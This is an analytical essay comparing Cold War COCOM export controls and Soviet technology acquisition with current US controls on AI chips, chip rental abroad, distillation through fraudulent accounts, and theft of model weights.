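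In 1982 the CIA said publicly that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology reaching the Soviet Union came through intelligence services. Other official statements that year put the share nearer 70 percent. The public versions did not list the items, so nobody outside the government could recalculate either figure. The agency probably drew on Farewell's papers but could not say so while the source was secret.

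The figure counted everything the intelligence services collected, including what they obtained openly by buying reports and ordering equipment through trading firms, so it is not the share that spies stole. It also depended on which items analysts judged militarily significant. The Soviet figures behind such estimates were themselves biased, because KGB officers wanted credit and the ministries had to justify their requests.

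American agencies had their own interests in the claim that three quarters of the important technology came through intelligence services. The Defense Department wanted tighter controls, and the Customs Service had just started Operation Exodus, a program for seizing illegal exports. The claim supported spending more on customs officers and counterintelligence, but it was not a good argument for refusing more licenses. If the claim was right, tighter licensing could directly affect only some of the technology.

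### Three networks

**Bruchhausen, 1977–80.** Werner Bruchhausen, a West German trader, controlled a group of companies in the Los Angeles area that the Russian-born Anatoli Maluta ran for him. The companies bought more than $10 million worth of American equipment, much of it for making and testing microchips, and shipped it under false descriptions to Bruchhausen's firms in West Germany. Those firms sent it on to the Soviet Union. A government computer specialist who studied the orders concluded that the buyers were equipping a complete chip factory with the best machines available.

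Anonymous letters to an American consulate in West Germany had described the scheme early on, but the Commerce Department had few investigators and was slow to follow up on the letters. In 1980 Customs agents opened one shipment, replaced the equipment with sand and let the crates go on to Moscow.

A court sentenced Maluta to five years in prison. Bruchhausen stayed in West Germany, out of reach of American prosecutors, until British police arrested him in London in 1985. After his extradition he received 15 years. In 1992 an American appeals court overturned his wire-fraud convictions. It held that his lies about the equipment's destination had not deprived the manufacturers of any property, because they had received the full price.

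**The VAX computers, 1983.** Another West German trader, Richard Müller, obtained a VAX 11/782, a powerful computer made by Digital Equipment, through a front company near Cape Town. South Africa did not belong to COCOM. The computer left Cape Town in containers on a Swedish freighter, the *Elgaren*, bound for northern Europe.

American officials learned of the shipment and asked West Germany for help. In November customs officers took three containers off the ship in Hamburg. The *Elgaren* sailed on to Sweden with the others, which Swedish customs seized at Helsingborg, and investigators later found more equipment elsewhere in the country. Sweden was also outside COCOM, so the seizure depended on its willingness to cooperate. Müller escaped. Digital Equipment paid $1.5 million the next year to settle charges over its compliance with export rules.

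**Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1982–84.** Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines in an order worth about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. The machines could move along nine axes at once to cut the very accurately shaped blades that quieter submarine propellers need. The Soviet navy had learned from the American naval officer John Walker, who began selling secrets to the KGB in the late 1960s, and from others that the United States could easily track its noisy submarines.

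COCOM did not allow the sale of machines this advanced. The Japanese exporters told their government that they were shipping a simpler model, and Kongsberg gave Norway a similarly false description.

A French company, Forest-Liné, had already sold the Soviets large milling machines, some with Kongsberg controls, in the 1970s. The earlier sale gave Toshiba Machine an excuse. It also made it harder to tell how much damage the Japanese machines had done, because some Soviet submarines had become quieter before those machines were in use.

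Kazuo Kumagai, a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, reported it to COCOM in December 1985. The Japanese trade ministry questioned the companies and accepted their denials. It reopened the case only after more pressure from Washington, and the story reached the press in March 1987.

Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 for an import ban. American computer companies that bought Toshiba parts lobbied for narrower sanctions. The law that Congress passed in August 1988 barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. The parent companies lost only US government contracts, with exceptions. Congress did not punish Forest-Liné.

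A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences. The fine was roughly a thousandth of the value of the sale. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan raised the maximum prison term for such offenses from three years to five. The American sanctions hurt far more than the fine and put pressure on the Japanese government, which had been slow to investigate.

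Informers exposed both the Bruchhausen and the Toshiba schemes. In each case, the export papers had looked normal, and officials did too little about the first warnings they received.

### Five ways to get a model's abilities

Someone who wants a restricted model's abilities can obtain or rent chips to train a rival model, use the restricted model under a false identity, copy its behavior, or steal it. The people enforcing the controls see different evidence in each case.

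| Route | What a controller can observe | Cold War counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Orders, customs records, power use, and whether the chips are where the buyer said | Front companies such as Bruchhausen's |
| Chips rented abroad | The customer's owners and how much computing it uses | Visiting scientists running programs on Western computers |
| Resold or disguised accounts | Payments, connections and patterns of use | A false end user on an export form |
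| Distillation | Large numbers of similar requests, often spread over many accounts | Copying a purchased machine, as Soviet-bloc engineers did with the IBM System/360 |
| Stolen weights | Unusual logins and large outgoing transfers, but little after the theft | Stolen blueprints, though these still required a factory |

### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is the form of evasion that has changed least since the Cold War. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These counts include only cases recorded in trade data or procurement records.

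The true total is probably far larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power there. Its 90 percent range was 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The research group made the estimate in two ways. It first added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false claims and for chips that might not have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators knew of about a quarter of the trade, but the share might be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by their likely sales and gave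 a fairly similar total.

About nine tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips came from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involved Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China, but its estimate is still less reliable than the long list of cases suggests. However, anyone can inspect and change the estimate's assumptions, which is a great advantage over the CIA's 75 percent figure.

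Trade statistics provide a rough check for smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ, but a gap this large is consistent with other evidence of smuggling through Malaysia.

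An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI based its method partly on CNAS's, so the broad agreement between the two estimates is not independent confirmation.

Chips are easier to check than most Soviet-era contraband because thousands of them together need a lot of electricity. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points to a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred. An official who knew the size of the order could have asked where the company planned to run them.

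Finding chips inside China is much harder. Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers there, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites. The nominal owner is a drone distributor that bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. According to a 2025 report, DeepSeek used thousands of chips that had been taken apart abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to the report, and Nvidia called that kind of smuggling "far-fetched".

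Penalties are heavier than in Toshiba Machine's day. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of that, for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through its Korean subsidiary. A penalty of twice the goods' value should deter a large American manufacturer, but it will deter a small trading company much less if its owners can abandon it and start another.

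### Renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company could rent them in another country. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), said that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese customer chips that required a license to ship to China.

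Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese companies probably also rent from data centers in the United States, but much less is known about that. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Nobody has a good count of the rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's available computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) and attributes most of it to Chinese-made chips and remote access. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the total. If Epoch AI's central estimate and ChinaTalk's total are both right, smuggled chips alone account for about 24 percent. Epoch AI puts the smuggled share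 higher, at about a third, because its total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed many of them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to Grunewald, this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

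But Megaspeed's independence was doubtful. Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. When reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, who said most of the directors were in China.

The Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), summarizing a *Financial Times* investigation, describes how the purchases got through. The United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but not its American affiliate, Aivres, which could still buy from Nvidia. Nvidia asked large buyers for three years of company records and evidence that most of their owners and managers were not Chinese. Megaspeed had grown out of the foreign arm of a Chinese games company, so it had past records to show. In late 2024, BIS officials visiting a Megaspeed site in Malaysia found advanced chips still in their boxes, which they took as a sign that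 the chips might be headed for China.

Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the government's request, and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told officials they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many chips those warehouses held. It also says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. The rentals are much better documented than the smuggling.

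In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, a week after the scandal broke, and the rule took effect three days later. The scandal may have affected the timing, but officials were already working on the problem. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August, after the success of Kimi K3, the government was reviewing how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

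The rule covers customers based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, and any company whose ultimate parent is based in any of them. A data center's supplier needs a license once such customers get more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

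If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, as assumed earlier, 760 chips would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips below the limit to run a model or train a small one. The rule counts data centers that share work over a network as one, to stop customers from splitting a large order among sites. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies if a data center starts serving a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Officials will consider license applications case by case. Retailers and social media companies do not need a license for systems that recommend products or posts.

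The separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption for companies based in the United States if the government receives the required monthly reports. Singapore is particularly hard to monitor through sales records. Asia Times reports that about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from there, but a billing address does not show where the chips went.

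Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers and check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The license requirement depends on what a supplier knows, but under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a supplier cannot safely avoid asking. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future supplies.

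These duties address the main weakness of COCOM's certificates, which recorded the buyer's promise at the time of sale. But they make private companies responsible for finding out who really controls a customer. Nvidia had already asked Megaspeed for evidence of ownership and accepted what it received. A data center owner also has a financial reason to believe a large customer, as IBM would have had with Intourist.

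The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may also put pressure on countries that tolerate evasion, through import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Congress made a similar threat against Japan and Norway through their companies in 1988. Malaysia has less reason than they did to give in to such pressure, because it never agreed to the American restrictions.

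### Accounts and distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month.

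Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages about 670 each. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so each account could have looked normal on its own. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts through their network addresses, timing and similar requests. A company can find such a pattern only while it keeps the logs, and a reseller that mixes in ordinary customers makes the pattern harder to see.

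The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusations. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier charge from OpenAI in material published with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*. The company said it had not trained its R1 reasoning model on examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers those models had written. Some imitation therefore happens without fraudulent accounts, because developers train on web pages that contain AI-written text.

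Anthropic's figures have the same weakness as the CIA's in 1982, since only the accuser has the evidence. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these developers and supports chip controls, which it argued distillation made more necessary. The account networks may well have existed on the scale it described, but that does not establish how much the Chinese models gained from them.

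If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million answers would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. That is negligible for teaching a model general knowledge, but developers use far smaller sets to teach particular skills, such as working through a programming problem. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges alone cannot account for its models' abilities, though MiniMax's 13 million might have saved it a good deal of work.

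In 2026 American officials took up the accusation, warning that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections (International Business Times, *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models*, 2026). In October the research group SCSP published a report on the practice, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. But developers also routinely distill their own models, and American companies allow customers to use model outputs for many purposes, so a controller has to judge the scale and intent of the requests.

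Soviet-bloc engineers spent years copying the IBM System/360, and their versions reached users well after IBM had moved on to newer machines. But a developer can distill answers from a new AI model within days of its release. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A developer can slow distillation by closing accounts, limiting how much of its reasoning a model reveals, or giving suspected distillers less useful answers. The CIA is said to have done something similar to the last of these after Farewell, when it supplied faulty goods. This method is riskier for a business than for a spy agency, because the business could mistakenly give bad answers to an honest customer.

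### Stolen weights

Anyone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself. There is no well-documented case of a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading closed model, but a successful theft might leave no public trace.

Two leaks of less valuable weights are better documented, and both came through people who had legitimate access. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model.

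Insiders have also taken related secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese companies. A recipient would still have needed engineers and equipment to use this know-how.

Defenders have the best chance of stopping a theft of model weights while the file is leaving the data center. A model the size of Kimi K3, at about 2.8 trillion bytes, would take about six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the data center limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the same copy would take about 260 days. A busy service needs more capacity than that to send its answers, so a practical limit would be higher. It could still stretch the theft from hours to days or weeks, during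 which someone might notice.

Once a model's weights have been stolen, export-control authorities can do very little. The new owners of a stolen VAX computer had to get spare parts and manuals without the maker's help, and each replacement they ordered gave customs another chance to catch them. Weights need no spare parts, and a thief can copy them to a second site as easily as to the first.

A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, so chip controls could limit how widely a government used it. The thief would also lack the developer's later improvements. Open models are only about three months behind the frontier, so a stolen model could lose most of its advantage in about that time unless the thief could get into the developer's network again.

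## Judging whether the controls worked

The Soviet Union obtained many of the computers that COCOM's members meant to keep from it, but the controls may still have worked by slowing it down.

### What would count as success

A government that refuses to sell a computer may want to stop the buyer from ever getting one, delay the buyer, or make the buyer pay more. It may also want to preserve its own country's lead. A control can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. If the Soviet Union obtained a machine in 1980 that it would otherwise have bought in 1975, the control delayed it by five years. But the West's lead also depends on its own progress, so the lead can grow without any delay if the West speeds up.

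In 1987, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, included raising Soviet costs among the aims of the controls. The controls forced the Soviet Union to pay for its own military research, including the dead ends, instead of using Western results.

| Aim | What happened | Verdict on COCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Soviet agencies acquired IBM and Digital Equipment computers and whole lines of chipmaking equipment | Failed for most kinds of computer |
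| Delay | Soviet-bloc copies reached users years after the originals | Probably succeeded, by an unknown amount |
| Higher cost | Moscow set aside about half a billion rubles a year for Western samples and documents, but they saved it research | Mixed |
| Preserved lead | The United States still led in every field of general-purpose computing in 1985 | The lead survived, for disputed reasons |

*Hard Then, Harder Now* also considers a more ambitious aim, keeping the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. COCOM failed by that standard, since Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades.

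### How large was the lead?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In a 1981 book on Soviet trade, Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Lind and Mastanduno cite both. Both men were well informed, but neither could observe how the Soviet Union would have progressed without the controls.

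The best-known figures come from the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years by 1985. It attributed most of the narrowing to Western chipmaking equipment, of which the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces. The equipment probably helped a good deal, but Soviet engineers had also gained ten years of experience, and comparing the lead at two dates cannot show how much each contributed.

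The department's figures are also hard to reconcile with Mountain's. In 1978 he put the lead at two to five years, but the department later said it had been 10 to 12 years at about that time. He may have meant only the part of the lead that controls had produced, or he may have been describing a wider range of electronics. If both estimates describe the same thing, at least one is badly wrong.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) counted the years from when an American company first delivered a civilian product to when a Soviet factory first delivered one that did the same job.

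| Product | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| High-performance disk storage | About 10 years |

Comparing countries by the dates of their first deliveries overstates the ability of a country that can build a few good machines but not many. The CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and price would add about four years to the gap in mainframes. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

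Other official estimates from the period varied just as widely. In 1983 American intelligence put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West in general, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. CNN Money (1985) reported that the Soviets were catching up in six of the 20 technologies the Pentagon considered most important. People could therefore cite official estimates to argue either that the controls were working or that they were collapsing.

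A lead in the laboratory is also worth less if the other side turns new technology into weapons faster. *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports*, published by the Heritage Foundation, claimed that the Soviet military did this in half the time the United States took. Suppose the United States has a chip five years before the Soviets get it, but needs 12 years to put it into a missile while they need six. The Soviet missile would be ready a year earlier. This does not seem to have happened in computing, since the CIA believed that Soviet weapons already in service also lagged in their use of computers.

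### The decision to copy IBM

Soviet computing began close to the front. In 1951 Soviet engineers had a working stored-program computer, one that holds its instructions in memory. The first British machine of this kind was only two years older, and no other country in continental Europe had built one. By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, explains what had happened in between. (Seymour Goodman later led the studies of performance thresholds for the US government.)

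American companies had discovered a huge market for computers in payroll, stock records and other office work. Soviet officials saw computers mainly as calculating machines for scientists and engineers, and Soviet factories produced few of the printers, storage devices and programs that offices need. In 1964–65 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers whose larger models could run programs written for the smaller ones. IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. Production of the Ural-10 series, a Soviet attempt at a similar family, probably never reached 1,000.

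On 30 December 1967 the Soviet Communist Party and Council of Ministers ordered a large program of computer production that would draw on Western equipment and expertise. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) describes the argument over it. Sergei Lebedev, a founder of Soviet computing, wanted to keep to Soviet designs. Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister of the radio industry, had been negotiating with Siemens of West Germany and International Computers Limited of Britain. The government chose to copy IBM's System/360, although IBM did not want to help. Sulim resigned in 1970, partly because he considered the System/360 already obsolete, and later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

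The choice made sense because the design was proven and East Germany was already copying it. Above all, IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of working years on programs that a compatible computer could run.

COCOM could do little to withhold those programs. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, and much of the documentation had been published. Several East European countries had legally bought small and medium-sized System/360 computers, which came with the software and the right to join IBM's main users' group. Goodman thought a serious attempt to deny the software would have harmed the United States more than the Soviet Union.

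The new Ryad computers ran IBM's software but used Soviet-bloc components. They took as long to develop as IBM's originals and were less reliable. The first Ryad models reached users seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. The second generation, which copied IBM's System/370, was just as late.

A country that copies foreign computers has to wait until a product succeeds, study it, redesign it for local parts and prepare a factory. If this takes seven years and the original manufacturer releases a new generation every six, the country will always be more than a generation behind, even if it never makes a mistake. It can avoid this lag only by copying faster or designing its own computers. The Soviet decision to copy made original design harder, since it moved money away from original civilian research and some of the best researchers left the field.

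Sulim's verdict may still be too harsh. By the late 1970s the Soviet bloc had several thousand Ryads in operation, with disk storage and printers that could handle Cyrillic text. The Ural series had given ordinary users nothing comparable. Work on original designs also continued, especially for the military.

### The embargo or the economy

One explanation for the lasting gap is that COCOM kept Soviet engineers from the components and factories they needed. The other is that the Soviet economy could not make good use of the technology it already had.

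The CIA listed nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computing, and export controls were not among them. The reasons included production quotas, secrecy between institutes, poor customer service, and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control over information. The Department of Defense, which had reason to emphasize its own controls, also blamed poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, and secrecy for Soviet dependence on Western innovation.

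Cases in which Western governments did not block a sale are better evidence than lists of causes. A Japanese company built the Soviets a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a radiation-resistant computer memory, and supplied enough documentation to build more. The factory opened in December 1976, the same year the Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory itself. It could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity for that period. The CIA report attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals and found no fault with the equipment.

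Soviet organizations also wasted computers built in their own bloc. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad for three hours a day instead of the planned 15, because the room had no air conditioning and the machine overheated. Goodman found that repairs taking hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. Factory managers earned bonuses for producing processors, so they had little reason to help distant customers keep them running.

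Western European companies could buy American computers freely, but the region's own manufacturers still fell far behind IBM. Failing to match the American industry was therefore normal, even without an embargo. The Soviet Union differed in how little its economy gained from computers, and much of this shortfall came from policies that Moscow could have changed, such as keeping its specialists from traveling abroad.

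There is also evidence that the controls mattered. If 2,500 pieces of Western equipment moved Soviet chipmaking forward by several years, going without them must have held it back. The same claim weakens the idea that Soviet industry could absorb no Western technology. The CIA expected complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West to narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. Goodman and colleagues, the American and Russian specialists who met in 1992, reported that both sides' security policies had isolated Soviet designers of powerful computers, who could not use Western components. Soviet industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western factories were putting over a million on a chip.

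One way to separate the two explanations is to check what happened when the controls became stricter. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* offers partial evidence from Soviet documents. About 70 percent of the items the Soviets acquired in the West from 1976 to 1980 were under export controls, and the share was apparently much the same in 1981–85, when the controls were tighter. Tightening did not noticeably shift Soviet collectors toward uncontrolled goods. But the share doesn't measure how many items they failed to get or how much longer it took to get each one. A longer control list would also have raised the share by itself.

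The explanations may be compatible. Cappiello argues that Western and Soviet policies together widened the gap. As Washington began to allow more computer sales to Eastern Europe in the 1960s, Soviet officials came to think that importing technology would be cheaper than developing it. On this account, loosening the embargo helped make the Soviet industry dependent on foreign technology. Her case relies heavily on how soon the Soviet decision followed the American one, and IBM's commercial success may be enough to explain the Soviet choice. Still, her argument is a good reason not to assume that stricter controls always leave the target further behind.

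### Did COCOM work?

Historians still disagree about whether the controls worked. The history in ChinaTalk concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but also describes enforcement as the committee's great weakness. It recounts how Soviet agencies undermined their own efforts when a truck factory, military plants, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer and bid up its price. An embargo makes such competition more expensive, but better coordination in Moscow would have avoided much of it.

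Lind and Mastanduno call the regime porous. They argue that the Soviets obtained most of the technology they needed, and that the Soviet economic system was the main obstacle to using it. As an example, they cite a Soviet chemical plant whose managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns. But they accept that well-coordinated controls plausibly helped preserve the Western lead.

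Both sides can be right if they are judging the controls against different aims. COCOM failed to deny the Soviet Union computers in general. It probably delayed Soviet computing, especially where engineers needed a steady supply of good components, though the Soviet economy probably did more damage to the field than the embargo did. Nobody has measured the delay well enough to say whether it outweighed the drawbacks of the controls.

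American export controls cost American companies $9.3 billion a year, according to a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report cited in *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. That was roughly 4 percent of American goods exports at the time. The figure covers the whole control system, not just the controls on computer sales to the Soviet Union. The article argues that the long-term cost was far higher, because the controls most restricted the newest products, where American companies had the greatest advantage.

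### Why China and AI models are a different test

China has shown that it can absorb foreign technology and improve on it. After losing access to the most advanced chipmaking machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used older ones to make chips that Lind and Mastanduno place only modestly behind the frontier, though fewer of them worked. AI developers linked larger numbers of weaker chips. Lind and Mastanduno quote one expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of Nvidia's export-grade H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That control failed to deny China the computing power, but by this estimate it raised the cost by tripling the number of chips the company had to buy.

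The inference that export controls are likely to achieve less against China than they did against the Soviet Union does not hold for every sale. A capable target loses more from each item it cannot get, although it is also much better at finding or making a substitute. The Uzbek institute would have lost three hours of computing a day if it had been refused a computer, while a well-run institute refused the same computer would have lost 15.

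The two writers go further and suggest that scarcity may have sped up Chinese innovation by forcing companies such as DeepSeek to write more efficient software. Scarcity probably did push engineers to do this. But once a company publishes an efficient method, American developers can use it too, on more chips. To support their argument, the writers need evidence that Chinese developers gained more from their new methods than they lost in computing power.

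A short delay can also matter more now than it did during the Cold War. Ryad mainframes arrived seven or eight years after IBM's, while open Chinese models now match earlier American scores after about three months. Three months would hardly have mattered to a Soviet ministry, but it could matter a great deal to a company that needs to fix its software before attackers get a model that can find the flaws.

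The small number of model developers should make denial easier, but some of them are in China, the country the controls target. Anyone can download a Chinese model that comes close to the frontier, whereas the Soviet Union never produced a computer that American customers wanted.

COCOM was meant to hold back a rival bloc. The American order of June 2026 grew out of a fear that someone would misuse a particular model, and it applied to foreigners everywhere. These aims call for different measures of success. Keeping a tool from 99 of a rival's 100 laboratories badly handicaps the rival, but if a control keeps it from 99 of 100 criminal groups, the remaining group may still use it to shut down a hospital.

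### Uranium as a precedent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposals for preventing AI misuse on controls on the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It calls for governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft, and have developers build in safeguards, so that terrorists cannot obtain dangerous abilities.

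Nuclear nonproliferation has a political advantage over COCOM as a precedent. The Soviet Union had good reason to break an embargo against itself, but it also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and it negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the United States. The United States and China could likewise agree that no criminal group should have a model capable of attacking a power grid, while still competing in other areas.

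The physical comparison between enriched uranium and advanced chips is weaker. Making highly enriched uranium takes a large plant, inspectors can weigh the product, and hardly any civilian customers want it. Advanced chips also come from very few factories, but companies buy millions of them for ordinary business. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

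Chemical weapons are a closer match, because industry uses many of the same ingredients. The Australia Group, an informal committee of governments, has coordinated export controls on these ingredients since 1985, and an international convention adds inspections of chemical plants. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo still made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it in 1994 and 1995. Model weights differ from all these materials because a thief can copy them.

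These controls are no easier to judge than COCOM. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Controls on materials deserve some of the credit, but so do alliances, the cost of a weapons program, and many governments' decision that they were safer without one. The weapons precedent helps predict who might cooperate and why, but it is a poor guide to how long a control on chips or weights would last.

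### What a gap of three months can mean

Analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models much as the CIA did in 1985, by counting how long the follower takes to match the leader. On Raschka's measure, the best open Chinese model was about three months behind in early December 2026. Epoch AI estimated at the start of that year that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two measures cover different models and tests, so the difference between their results is not proof that the gap has halved. In July, the gap on the hardest cyberattacks was wider than general scores suggested.

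A gap that stayed the same for years would not show that American controls were maintaining it. The two generations of Ryad computers were equally late because copying IBM's machines took equally long both times. If Chinese developers learn mainly from American releases, through distillation or reading about them, their delay could remain at three months with or without chip controls.

A control could also be working better every year while the gap in months stays the same, because the same delay leaves a follower with a smaller share of the leader's resources when growth speeds up. Suppose the resources behind the best models, counting both computing power and better methods, grow tenfold a year. A developer three months behind then has about 56 percent of the leader's resources (1 ÷ 10^0.25). If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, a developer still three months behind has only about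 32 percent.

Scores also don't measure how many people a model can serve, just as the date of a Soviet mainframe's first delivery didn't measure how many were built. Kimi K3 scored well, but Moonshot soon lacked the computing capacity to take on new subscribers. Chip controls may do little to delay an excellent Chinese model but greatly limit how many people can use it.

France, Britain and Japan can buy American chips far more easily than China can, yet none of them has a leading model. Access to chips is not enough to produce one, just as access to IBM was not enough for Western Europe's computer makers. This does not show how far ahead China would be with the same access.

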